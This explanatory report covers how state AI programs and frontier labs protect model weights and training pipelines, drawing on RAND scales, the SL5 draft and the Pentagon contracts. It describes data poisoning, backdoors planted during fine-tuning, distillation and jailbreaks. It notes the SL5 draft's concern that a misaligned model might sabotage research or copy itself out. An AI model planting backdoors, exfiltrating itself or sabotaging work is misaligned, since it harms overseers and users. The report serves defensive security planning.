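# Security of model weights and training pipelines at state-sponsored AI programs

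## Model weights, training pipelines and state AI programs

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training software sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model text, images and other data, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the next ones. Anyone with the finished file can run the model and alter it. The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people that produce the file.

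Private companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and governments have become important customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with those three companies and xAI, according to documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Some of the resulting tools now run on classified networks, which hold secret information and are kept separate from the internet. The term "state AI program" covers any AI built, funded or run for a government's national security work, whoever owns the model. A foreign intelligence service could target such a program to steal a model that would be expensive to build, or to tamper with one that another country's analysts and officers rely on.

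### From raw data to a running model

The training pipeline starts with raw data, which developers often scrape from public sources or buy from commercial aggregators. They therefore have only partial control over it, as the research organization RAND (2024) notes in its study of how to protect weights. A thief gains little by copying public web pages but could gain more from a private or classified collection. The larger risk with public data is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt this. Engineers then filter the data and convert it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Because the filtering code affects what the model learns, an attacker could skew the model by secretly changing that code, without altering any documents.

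Pretraining, the long first round of training, takes most of the money. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. An intruder at this stage could steal the training code, which contains much of what the lab knows about training methods. The intruder could also change the code or stop the run. Stopping it may take little effort. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failure can halt a run of several weeks. Some defective chips keep running and return wrong arithmetic without triggering an alarm. Careful sabotage would be hard to distinguish from such frequent ordinary faults.

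Operators save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so that a run can resume from the last one if a machine fails. This leaves a series of files worth stealing, some of them created long before there is a product. An altered checkpoint is also a problem for any model later trained from it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Labs use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and a government customer can use it to fit a model to intelligence or military work. The data can be more revealing than anything in pretraining because somebody selected it. For example, a set of intelligence reports shows what an agency collects and what it wants to know. An attacker who tampers with fine-tuning could leave a backdoor in the model, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular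 trigger.

At deployment, operators copy the weights onto the machines that answer users' requests. Outsiders can then attack without access to the weights file. In distillation, they send a model many queries and train a smaller model on the query-answer pairs until it copies much of the original's ability. Many deployed models also look up documents as they answer, so an intruder could steal those documents, or edit them to change the answers without altering the weights.

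People with legitimate access are present at every stage. An insider threat is harm done by such a person, whether willing, coerced or deceived. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among the insiders because labs give them access and let them act.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group the possible harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read or copy something, and a spy who copies a lab's weights breaches it. Integrity means that something stays as its owners intended, and an attacker can breach it, for example, by poisoning the fine-tuning data of an image-analysis model so that the model overlooks one type of aircraft. Availability means that authorized users can use a system when they need it, and an attacker can prevent this by flooding a deployed model with requests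 that require heavy computation.

These properties need separate headings because a measure that protects one can do nothing for another, or even harm it. Encrypting a file of weights protects it from theft but does not fix a poisoned model. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, makes theft much harder but delays repairs.

Public research has given uneven attention to confidentiality, integrity and availability. RAND deliberately limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out integrity and availability. That is a sensible place to start for a frontier lab with a valuable secret, but it may not be for an army. An army can even choose an open model, whose weights anyone may download, and RAND observes that there is no value in guarding particular copies of such a model from theft. The army would still need to know that nobody had altered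 its copy, and if it fine-tuned the model on secret files, it would have to keep the new weights secret.

### Why weights are an unusual secret

Stolen model weights need less work than most stolen secrets before they are useful. A thief with the blueprints of a jet engine still needs a factory, alloys and engineers who can interpret the drawings, whereas weights are closer to the finished engine. RAND argues that they embody everything that was hard about making the model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in training methods. Someone who wanted to reproduce the model without stealing the weights would need all of those.

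Someone who steals the weights file needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running the models of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the structure that developers fix before training begins, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the lab placed on its own copy.

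Unlike model weights, research ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize an architecture, and that many people at a lab need to know it, including those who look for improvements and those who make the model run efficiently. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which is far too much to memorize, and defenders may notice a file that size moving across a network. Most people only need to send the model inputs and get outputs back, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that does not allow copying.

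Much discussion of AI security centers on weights because they are the most valuable thing to steal and perhaps also the easiest to protect. But securing the weights protects only one model. A rival who learns how the lab trains its models can use that knowledge to build the next one. Protecting that knowledge means limiting what researchers can tell each other, which burdens a research organization much more than guarding a file does.

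### Who holds the weights

"State-sponsored" AI covers at least four arrangements, and control over the weights differs in each.

A government that trains its own model holds the data, every checkpoint and the final weights, and only its own staff and contractors can change them, but it also has to defend the whole pipeline. The closest publicly known American example seems to be a Pentagon plan, first reported by MIT Technology Review, to train military versions of commercial models on classified data. According to The Decoder, AI companies would do the training inside secure environments, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the Pentagon would train copies of the models in a data center cleared for classified projects. Either way, the starting weights would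 come from a company and could carry any flaw planted during its pretraining. The Pentagon's ownership of the data also doesn't settle who would own the weights trained on it, which might need the same protection as the intelligence reports in that data.

A government can instead install a finished commercial model on its own network. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has installed OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). The government or its contractor then holds the model weights, and the developer may be unable to monitor them at all.

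The best evidence on that loss of visibility comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company kept backdoor access to its models after delivery. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the government has backed away from this theory and that it is undisputed that Anthropic has no such access once a model is running in a national security system. The department uses Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A monitor attached to Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's limits on use bind the department only by contract.

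According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Anthropic can update a deployed model only if the government and its cloud provider approve. Anthropic also argued in a filing, covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that the department can test models before deployment. This testing is important because it is one of the customer's few ways to check the integrity of weights that somebody else trained.

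The third possibility is that a vendor keeps the model in a cloud and serves it to the government from there. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work in which OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, updates the classifiers that watch for forbidden uses, and keeps cleared employees involved. The company or its cloud provider holds the weights, and the company decides on changes to the safety software. Unclassified work can follow the same pattern. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, report plans to offer ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform for sensitive but unclassified tasks. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the department's classified networks, but the announcement alone did not establish who would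 control each model.

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases are in tension. OpenAI offers its continuing ability to update the safety software as a safeguard, while the government's original complaint against Anthropic was that a vendor with continuing access could do harm. Both points are reasonable. A spy inside the vendor might use the same channel the vendor uses to fix the system, but closing that channel means the customer must find and fix faults without much help. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" in shared data centers: users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and operators want protection from both groups' code.

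Finally, a private lab can keep and modify its own weights while the state helps to protect them. This help may be only published advice, such as NIST's draft on data centers, which private organizations may follow or ignore. It can also be less visible. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes work between the White House and AI firms as secret safety measures. State help can also turn into control. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed government approval before offering its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction applied even to the company's own non-American employees, which gave the government a say in which of the lab's staff could use the models even though it did not have the weights.

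### The limits of the public record

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice that its weights have been stolen. RAND counts one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case, a Meta model in 2023, became known because the weights appeared online. An intelligence service that copied a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so known leaks are a poor guide to how often spies succeed.

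Governments classify much of the rest. The Intercept had to sue to get about 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted. In OpenAI's amended contract, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, so it is hard for outsiders to check the company's public account of its controls against the terms it signed. Released documents can also mislead. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract clause calling for a model that would seldom refuse requests. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told the reporters to disregard that. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft.

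The press sometimes reports suspicions without the evidence for them. In another June report, Fortune (2026) repeated a story from the news outlet Semafor that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of exploiting a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in an Anthropic model. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. RAND's list of attack methods also includes a small number that several experts vouched for but that no public evidence supports.

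Companies choose what to disclose about their security. They sometimes withhold details for good reason, since a full account of a lab's defenses would help an attacker, but their choices also serve their own interests. Anthropic explained how little access it had while fighting an accusation of potential sabotage, and OpenAI described its safeguards while defending a contested deal. Anthropic's account became more credible when the government stopped disputing it in court, but most company statements about security are never tested that way.

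A lab with no known breach may have excellent security, poor detection or good luck, which makes any comparison between frontier labs and the defense world uncertain. Defense organizations use many precautions, including air gaps, clearances, compartmentalization (giving each person only the information their task requires) and two-person rules (requiring two authorized people for a sensitive action). RAND's scale of protection runs from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Frontier research, however, depends on many people knowing how the models work, and the business depends on serving those models online. The main questions are whether defense security actually keeps capable states away from weights and pipelines, and how much research a lab would give up to have it.

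## Expert assessments of who would attack and what would stop them

Few thefts are publicly known, so people who plan AI security rely heavily on expert judgment. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study of who might steal a frontier model, how they would do it and what it would take to stop them.

### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, official documents and press reports for examples of real attacks.

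The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

Ordinary hacking accounts for 15 of the 38 attack vectors, in four categories: running unauthorized code on a lab's computers, taking over employees' accounts, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it (for example, by finding a less protected copy of the weights). Another five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three go through suppliers, and three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or getting into an air-gapped system. Seven are physical, ranging from a planted device to a military takeover. The last five work through people and organizations,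 for example by bribing an employee or getting a spy hired.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Comparable to | Time and budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable security professional | Weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
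| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months, $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, backed by a state | A year, $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

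RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because it thinks defending against either takes about the same investment. A disgruntled researcher has less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but starts with access to the lab's systems.

The budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The OC4 estimate seems plausible, since a Washington Post story that RAND cites reported 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, though some may have been much smaller.

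States also have advantages beyond their budgets, such as being able to reuse tools and access they have already paid for. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, pointed to a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and companies with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government. Nevo said the government then passes the flaws to its own hackers. A state can thus arrange a steady supply of unknown flaws, which a criminal group would have to find or buy one at a time.

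### What the experts thought each attacker could do

The experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is roughly the likelihood that one operation could carry out the attack and get closer to the weights, even if stealing them took several more steps. The experts were to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, except that if a vector consisted of beating a particular defense, such as an air gap, that defense was in place. These five rows from RAND show how much the scores vary.

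| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing employees or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Anyone can try to trick an employee, so extra money helps an attacker little with that. But the experts thought getting a spy hired was barely feasible for criminals and highly feasible for a top-priority state operation. A lab that screens job applicants only for ordinary dishonesty has probably not prepared for spies.

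The air-gap row matters most for comparing labs with defense organizations. The experts thought an air gap would usually stop a standard operation by an intelligence agency, but they gave top-priority operations a 4. Taking a network off the internet therefore leaves only the most capable attackers as likely thieves.

All of these scores are for a single attempt. If an operation had a one-in-five chance of success, five independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the defender. Still, a lab that several states want to steal from is at greater risk than any single score suggests.

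### The five security levels

Each RAND security level is a set of measures meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial products and practices, such as multifactor authentication and access logs, and stops only trivial attacks. At SL2, an organization does the basics thoroughly, keeps its weights on servers rather than laptops, and brings in outsiders to test its defenses. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

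SL3 starts from the assumption that the attacker already has some access. Fewer people are allowed to work with the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. A thief has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, and confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs by keeping data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's operator. At this level a thief has to get through four independent layers.

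At SL5, RAND's highest security level, all weights except copies in production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, with protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, whereas it describes each lower level as likely to stop the attacks it is designed for. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to reach it.

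Spending more on one security measure doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab could harden its software against every known attack and still lose its weights to an employee who took a bribe.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, which are the ones that matter against states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that both extremes were probably wrong. States have taken secrets from too many well-defended organizations for standard industry practice to be enough, but they have also failed to get some secrets they wanted. Nevo saw "huge uncertainty" between the two extremes.

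Experts disagreed about how many people should be able to read the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo's arithmetic supports the stricter view. If a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees with full access won't steal the weights, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten employees, it is about 82%. The 98% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why reducing the number of people with access can matter as much as vetting them better. The copy-resistant software required at SL3 eases the conflict between the two views.

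The experts also agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which ones contribute most to security. The scale is therefore little help to a lab that can afford only half of the SL4 measures and has to choose among them.

### Planning for the most capable attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in 2025, is trying to make the top level achievable. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This repeats RAND's definition of OC5 almost word for word, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate of what states can do.

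The draft adds an explanation of why a state might spend so much. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab's best model would be valuable mostly for the research it does inside the company, including work on its own successors. A rival state would then have reason both to steal the model and to stop the lab from using it.

They therefore aim to protect more than RAND did in 2024. Their list includes research code, inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could use for distillation, and they want to preserve integrity and availability as well as secrecy. They also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on controls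 that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialized chips.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites would withstand attack by a state. If the links would not, a lab might have to train each protected model in a single facility or carry large transfers between sites on physical media. These are large gaps in a plan meant to work within two or three years.

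### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND scale to the methods that produce models. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year. A thief who learned the methods would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, so stolen methods are worth most to a state or company that already has a serious AI program.

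Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, and others fit in a few sentences but can be just as valuable. The attention mechanism behind nearly all modern language models is a compact idea, and experts at the RAND workshop said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call. SL4's limit on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including surveillance from outside a building, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and the risk from former employees. The experts worried most about human intelligence, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or party. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes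 than on the attacker's skill.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter at each level. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third introduces formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. They acknowledge that this is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

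The experts split partly by profession. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing or shielding against stray radio signals was worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought these measures essential against states. It's hard for outsiders to tell who is right, because former intelligence officers may have seen attacks that the others haven't, or they may be recommending what they are used to.

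### What officials say

Governments' public warnings have become much more direct. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about Chinese distillation of American models. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the campaigns had been under way since late 2024 (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

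The advisory is a useful check on the 2024 scores. RAND's experts gave distillation only a 2 for standard state operations, but if the agencies are right, companies were doing it on an industrial scale within months. The technique may have become easier or more rewarding as models improved. The agencies may also be counting partial copies that the experts would not have considered successful. The experts had said that their scores for AI-specific attacks were very uncertain, and the researchers warned that feasibility could change.

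On December 8, 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" American labs' "models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This fits the RAND work well, since it lists research and people alongside models. But the agency also had a reputation to defend. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) describes the statement as an apparent response to reports that the NSA was considering restrictions on cryptography research and that labs had paused such work under pressure. The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

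The NSA is better placed than almost anyone to know who is targeting the labs, so its statement is real evidence that spies are trying, but not of how often they succeed.

### What an attacker wants from a state program and from a lab

Most of this work concerns labs. A state program can hold much the same model and attract spies for different reasons.

| Aim | State AI program | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
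| Stealing the model | Weights that may have absorbed secrets from classified training data | Weights that would cost a fortune to reproduce and are ready to use |
| Learning from it | What the state can do with AI, what it asks about and where its model fails | Training methods that would improve the thief's own models |
| Sabotage | A model that misleads analysts or fails in a crisis | A delay to a rival's research, or a flaw that spreads to customers |
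| Access | A way into other classified systems | Computing power, customers' data and a route to customers, including governments |

A foreign intelligence service might want a frontier model for its own country and also want to know how a rival's military uses AI. In this hypothetical case, the military's model came from a commercial lab, was then trained further on intelligence reports, and runs on an air-gapped classified network.

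The service has many ways to attack the lab. RAND scores a standard OC4 operation at 5 for tricking employees, 5 for attacks through the lab's equipment and software suppliers, and 4 for bribery. These scores are for a lab with only basic security, and a frontier lab should have better. Even so, the lab has thousands of outside connections, and its staff talk to other researchers. If the service can't reach the weights, it may still obtain a training method.

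The military network is harder to breach. Reaching an air-gapped system rates a 2 at OC4 and a 4 at OC5, so the service might need one of its few top-priority operations or a recruit with a clearance. It would have little reason to steal the commercial weights there if it could steal them more easily from the lab. It would want the version trained on intelligence reports, or a record of the questions officers ask the model. A few pages of those questions might be more valuable to it than the weights, and an insider could memorize them.

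If an intelligence service planted a backdoor while the lab was training the model, the military might carry it across the air gap itself when it installed the finished weights. The military's tests might catch it. RAND's 2024 scores don't cover this kind of sabotage because they deal only with theft.

The SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, is a precedent for one state attacking both government and industry through a shared supplier. Tampered software updates reached about 18,000 organizations. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers then picked more than 200 to exploit, including Microsoft, the security company FireEye, the Pentagon and the Treasury. Nobody caught them for about 14 months.

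### How far to trust the experts

This method is useful because it makes vague fears comparable. An outsider can now ask whether a lab's weights are secure against OC3 or OC4 attackers, whereas before 2024 a lab could call its weights "secure" without saying against whom. The experts' scores also give reasons to worry about bribery before an armed break-in. The ranking drew on people who seldom share what they know in public, including government specialists and the labs' own security staff.

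The scores are much less reliable than they look. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a "center of mass" of opinion, which the researchers distinguish from a mathematical average, and it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It also combines whether an attacker could do something with whether they would choose to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected yes-or-no judgments from 20 participants, ten of whom took part remotely on their own schedule, and converted the totals to a five-point scale.

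Nobody has tested either set of scores against a count of real attempts. This may not matter much for amateurs and ordinary criminals, because companies see tens of thousands of such attacks every year, according to Nevo. For OC4 and OC5, the public record is thin, and the attacks missing from it probably aren't a random sample. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders can't verify this.

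Some of the people involved also have a stake in the answer. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 study, is chief executive of a security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* page. The SL5 Task Force exists to make SL5 possible, and its contributors include people who sell security products. The 2024 study calls for investment well beyond what labs seemed likely to make, but nearly half of the people interviewed for it worked for frontier AI companies, which would have to pay for the measures and work under them. These interests may partly cancel out, though there's no way to know by how much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more neutral. They describe what each level of protection would take and leave open which ideas deserve it.

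The assessments are not independent of one another. Nevo and Henry Bradley helped write both RAND studies. Thiergart and colleagues thank several people whom RAND also thanked in 2024, among them Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. Where the later documents agree with the first, it is partly because the same people are repeating their views.

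## Published security rules for classified computing and AI data centers

The US government has spent decades writing rules for protecting secrets from capable spies, and much of this material is public. Since 2025, several groups have tried to adapt those rules to AI. Published rules are good evidence of what a defense organization is supposed to do and of what planners want AI labs to do, but not that anyone follows them.

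### What classified security requires

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705. Thiergart and colleagues summarize the main requirements in their draft SL5 standard. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and air ducts pass through, and must muffle speech enough that nobody outside can follow it. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret papers are kept in locked containers, or within five if staff are allowed to leave them out. These rules are meant to stop burglars, eavesdroppers and people planting devices.

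Computers also emit faint radio signals and cause small fluctuations in the power they draw, and a spy with good equipment can sometimes use these to work out what a machine is processing. TEMPEST is the government's name for both the problem and the countermeasures, which include metal shielding and dedicated power equipment. One National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures calls for 100 decibels of attenuation, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. A cable that carries unencrypted secrets out of a secure area needs its own protection, such as a hardened conduit or an alarm.

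Physical barriers don't stop people who are allowed in, so applicants for a security clearance must fill out a long questionnaire about their lives, the SF-86, and the government investigates them. This is meant to keep out spies and people whom a spy could easily bribe or blackmail. Agencies that handle classified information must also run insider threat programs, which monitor people after they are hired. NIST recommends that these programs use personnel records, because some insider crimes come after a pattern of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues.

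The two-person rule covers cases where vetting fails, because one dishonest employee can't carry out a sensitive action alone. Two employees could still conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response.

Before a SCIF can hold classified information, a government official has to accredit it by confirming that it meets the standard. This prevents the people who built the room from approving it themselves and gives other agencies a reason to trust it.

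A commercial cloud company that handles information classified as secret for the Defense Department must meet a standard called Impact Level 6. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, this standard combines four sets of rules: the strictest version of the government's general cloud standard (FedRAMP High), the rules for national security systems, additional rules for classified information, and FedRAMP+. If two sets conflict, the one later in that list applies. The purpose is to give secret information on a company's machines the protection it would need on the government's own.

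Equipment called a cross-domain solution controls data moving between networks with different classifications. It is meant to stop secrets from leaking out and malicious code from getting in. It may let data through in only one direction, block files that contain forbidden material, or hold doubtful files until a person has looked at them. NIST notes that the more advanced filters are generally not available in ordinary commercial products, so a lab could not simply buy the same protection.

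### Why AI data centers fit the rules badly

Most of these rules were written for documents, conversations and ordinary computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) checks widely used security standards against a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. Its main finding is that none of the standards were designed for AI training. The foundation believes they work well for the systems they were written for, and that many of their controls still apply.

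The first mismatch is in network traffic. A company usually defends the border of its network and inspects traffic at chokepoints inside it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the AI chips, at volumes that may overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools, and the networks connecting the chips have no natural place to inspect it. An intruder who reached those networks might therefore be hard to detect.

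Another problem is the small controllers that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that they work independently of the server's operating system and can change how it starts up. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove an attacker who has altered the code at that level. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in through the management network could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating that network as one of the most sensitive systems in the building, and recommends much the same for checkpoint storage.

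Responding to an attack is also harder for a lab than for an ordinary company, which can disconnect a server it suspects is compromised. A lab that disconnects part of a training cluster may lose days of expensive computing, so its security team will be under pressure to be sure before it acts, and an attacker benefits from the delay.

Governments already have experience with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, which resemble AI clusters. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) adapted 60 standard security controls to these supercomputers. In SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson ask how far that work applies to AI clusters.

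Scientific supercomputing centers and AI data centers have the same four zones, for computing, storage, management and outside access. They differ most in outside access. A scientific supercomputer mostly runs jobs for known users. An AI data center may answer requests from the public, fetch outside documents while it answers and share its hardware among many customers, so attackers have many more ways to reach it. The largest AI data centers are also now larger than the fastest scientific supercomputers, which makes them harder to monitor.

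Auditing also differs, because a traditional auditor checks a system at one point in time, and AI developers change their models and data too often for a single check to be very informative. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic records of every point where data enters or changes, from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Nobody can fully trace that influence, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that it's difficult to prove a model hasn't memorized sensitive material. An official in a state program who has to decide how to classify a fine-tuned model therefore can't easily find out which secrets it contains.

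The draft's recommendations are fairly general and include continuous checks on every user and device, hardware that verifies software before running it, and human approval before a model goes into service. They cover only the computing systems, because NIST has left buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. In the draft, published in mid-2026, Guo and Tomlinson also say that established standards specific to AI data center security are lacking.

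### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public attempt to fill the gap is a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, which means it keeps the catalog's text and adds requirements for a particular use. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends an overlay, starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. The 2025 overlay for scientific supercomputers started from the moderate set. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on Impact Level 6, which is stricter than either.

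The draft has 43 controls from ten of the catalog's families. Eleven of the controls protect systems and communications, nine deal with suppliers, and only three fall under personnel security, though a separate document covers staff vetting in detail. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it leaves out most of what a lab would need.

The design has an air-gapped network with "weight enclaves" inside it. The outer network holds the lab's model development and research. It can include distant offices and data centers, joined by encrypted lines, but every place with access to it must be a secure room built to the relevant parts of Directive 705. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and the rooms may not contain cameras, microphones or video conferencing equipment. Only the enclaves hold the most sensitive weights and the systems that need direct access to them.

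Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model using a new method. The researcher writes the code on the outer network and can try it there on a less sensitive model. Before the code can access the protected weights, it has to go through testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature and run only signed code. If the run fails, the researcher can't open a live session in the enclave to find out why, because the draft bans interactive coding there. The corrected code has to go through testing and signing again.

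This would probably be hardest on interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. They need direct access to the weights, and they often choose each experiment based on the result of the last.

Thiergart and colleagues set looser rules for the outer network because they expect AI models to write and run many experiments there. These experiments may run without full human review if they stay in confined machines with few privileges. This speeds up research but puts code that hasn't been fully reviewed on the same network as the lab's research secrets, so protecting those secrets depends heavily on the confinement.

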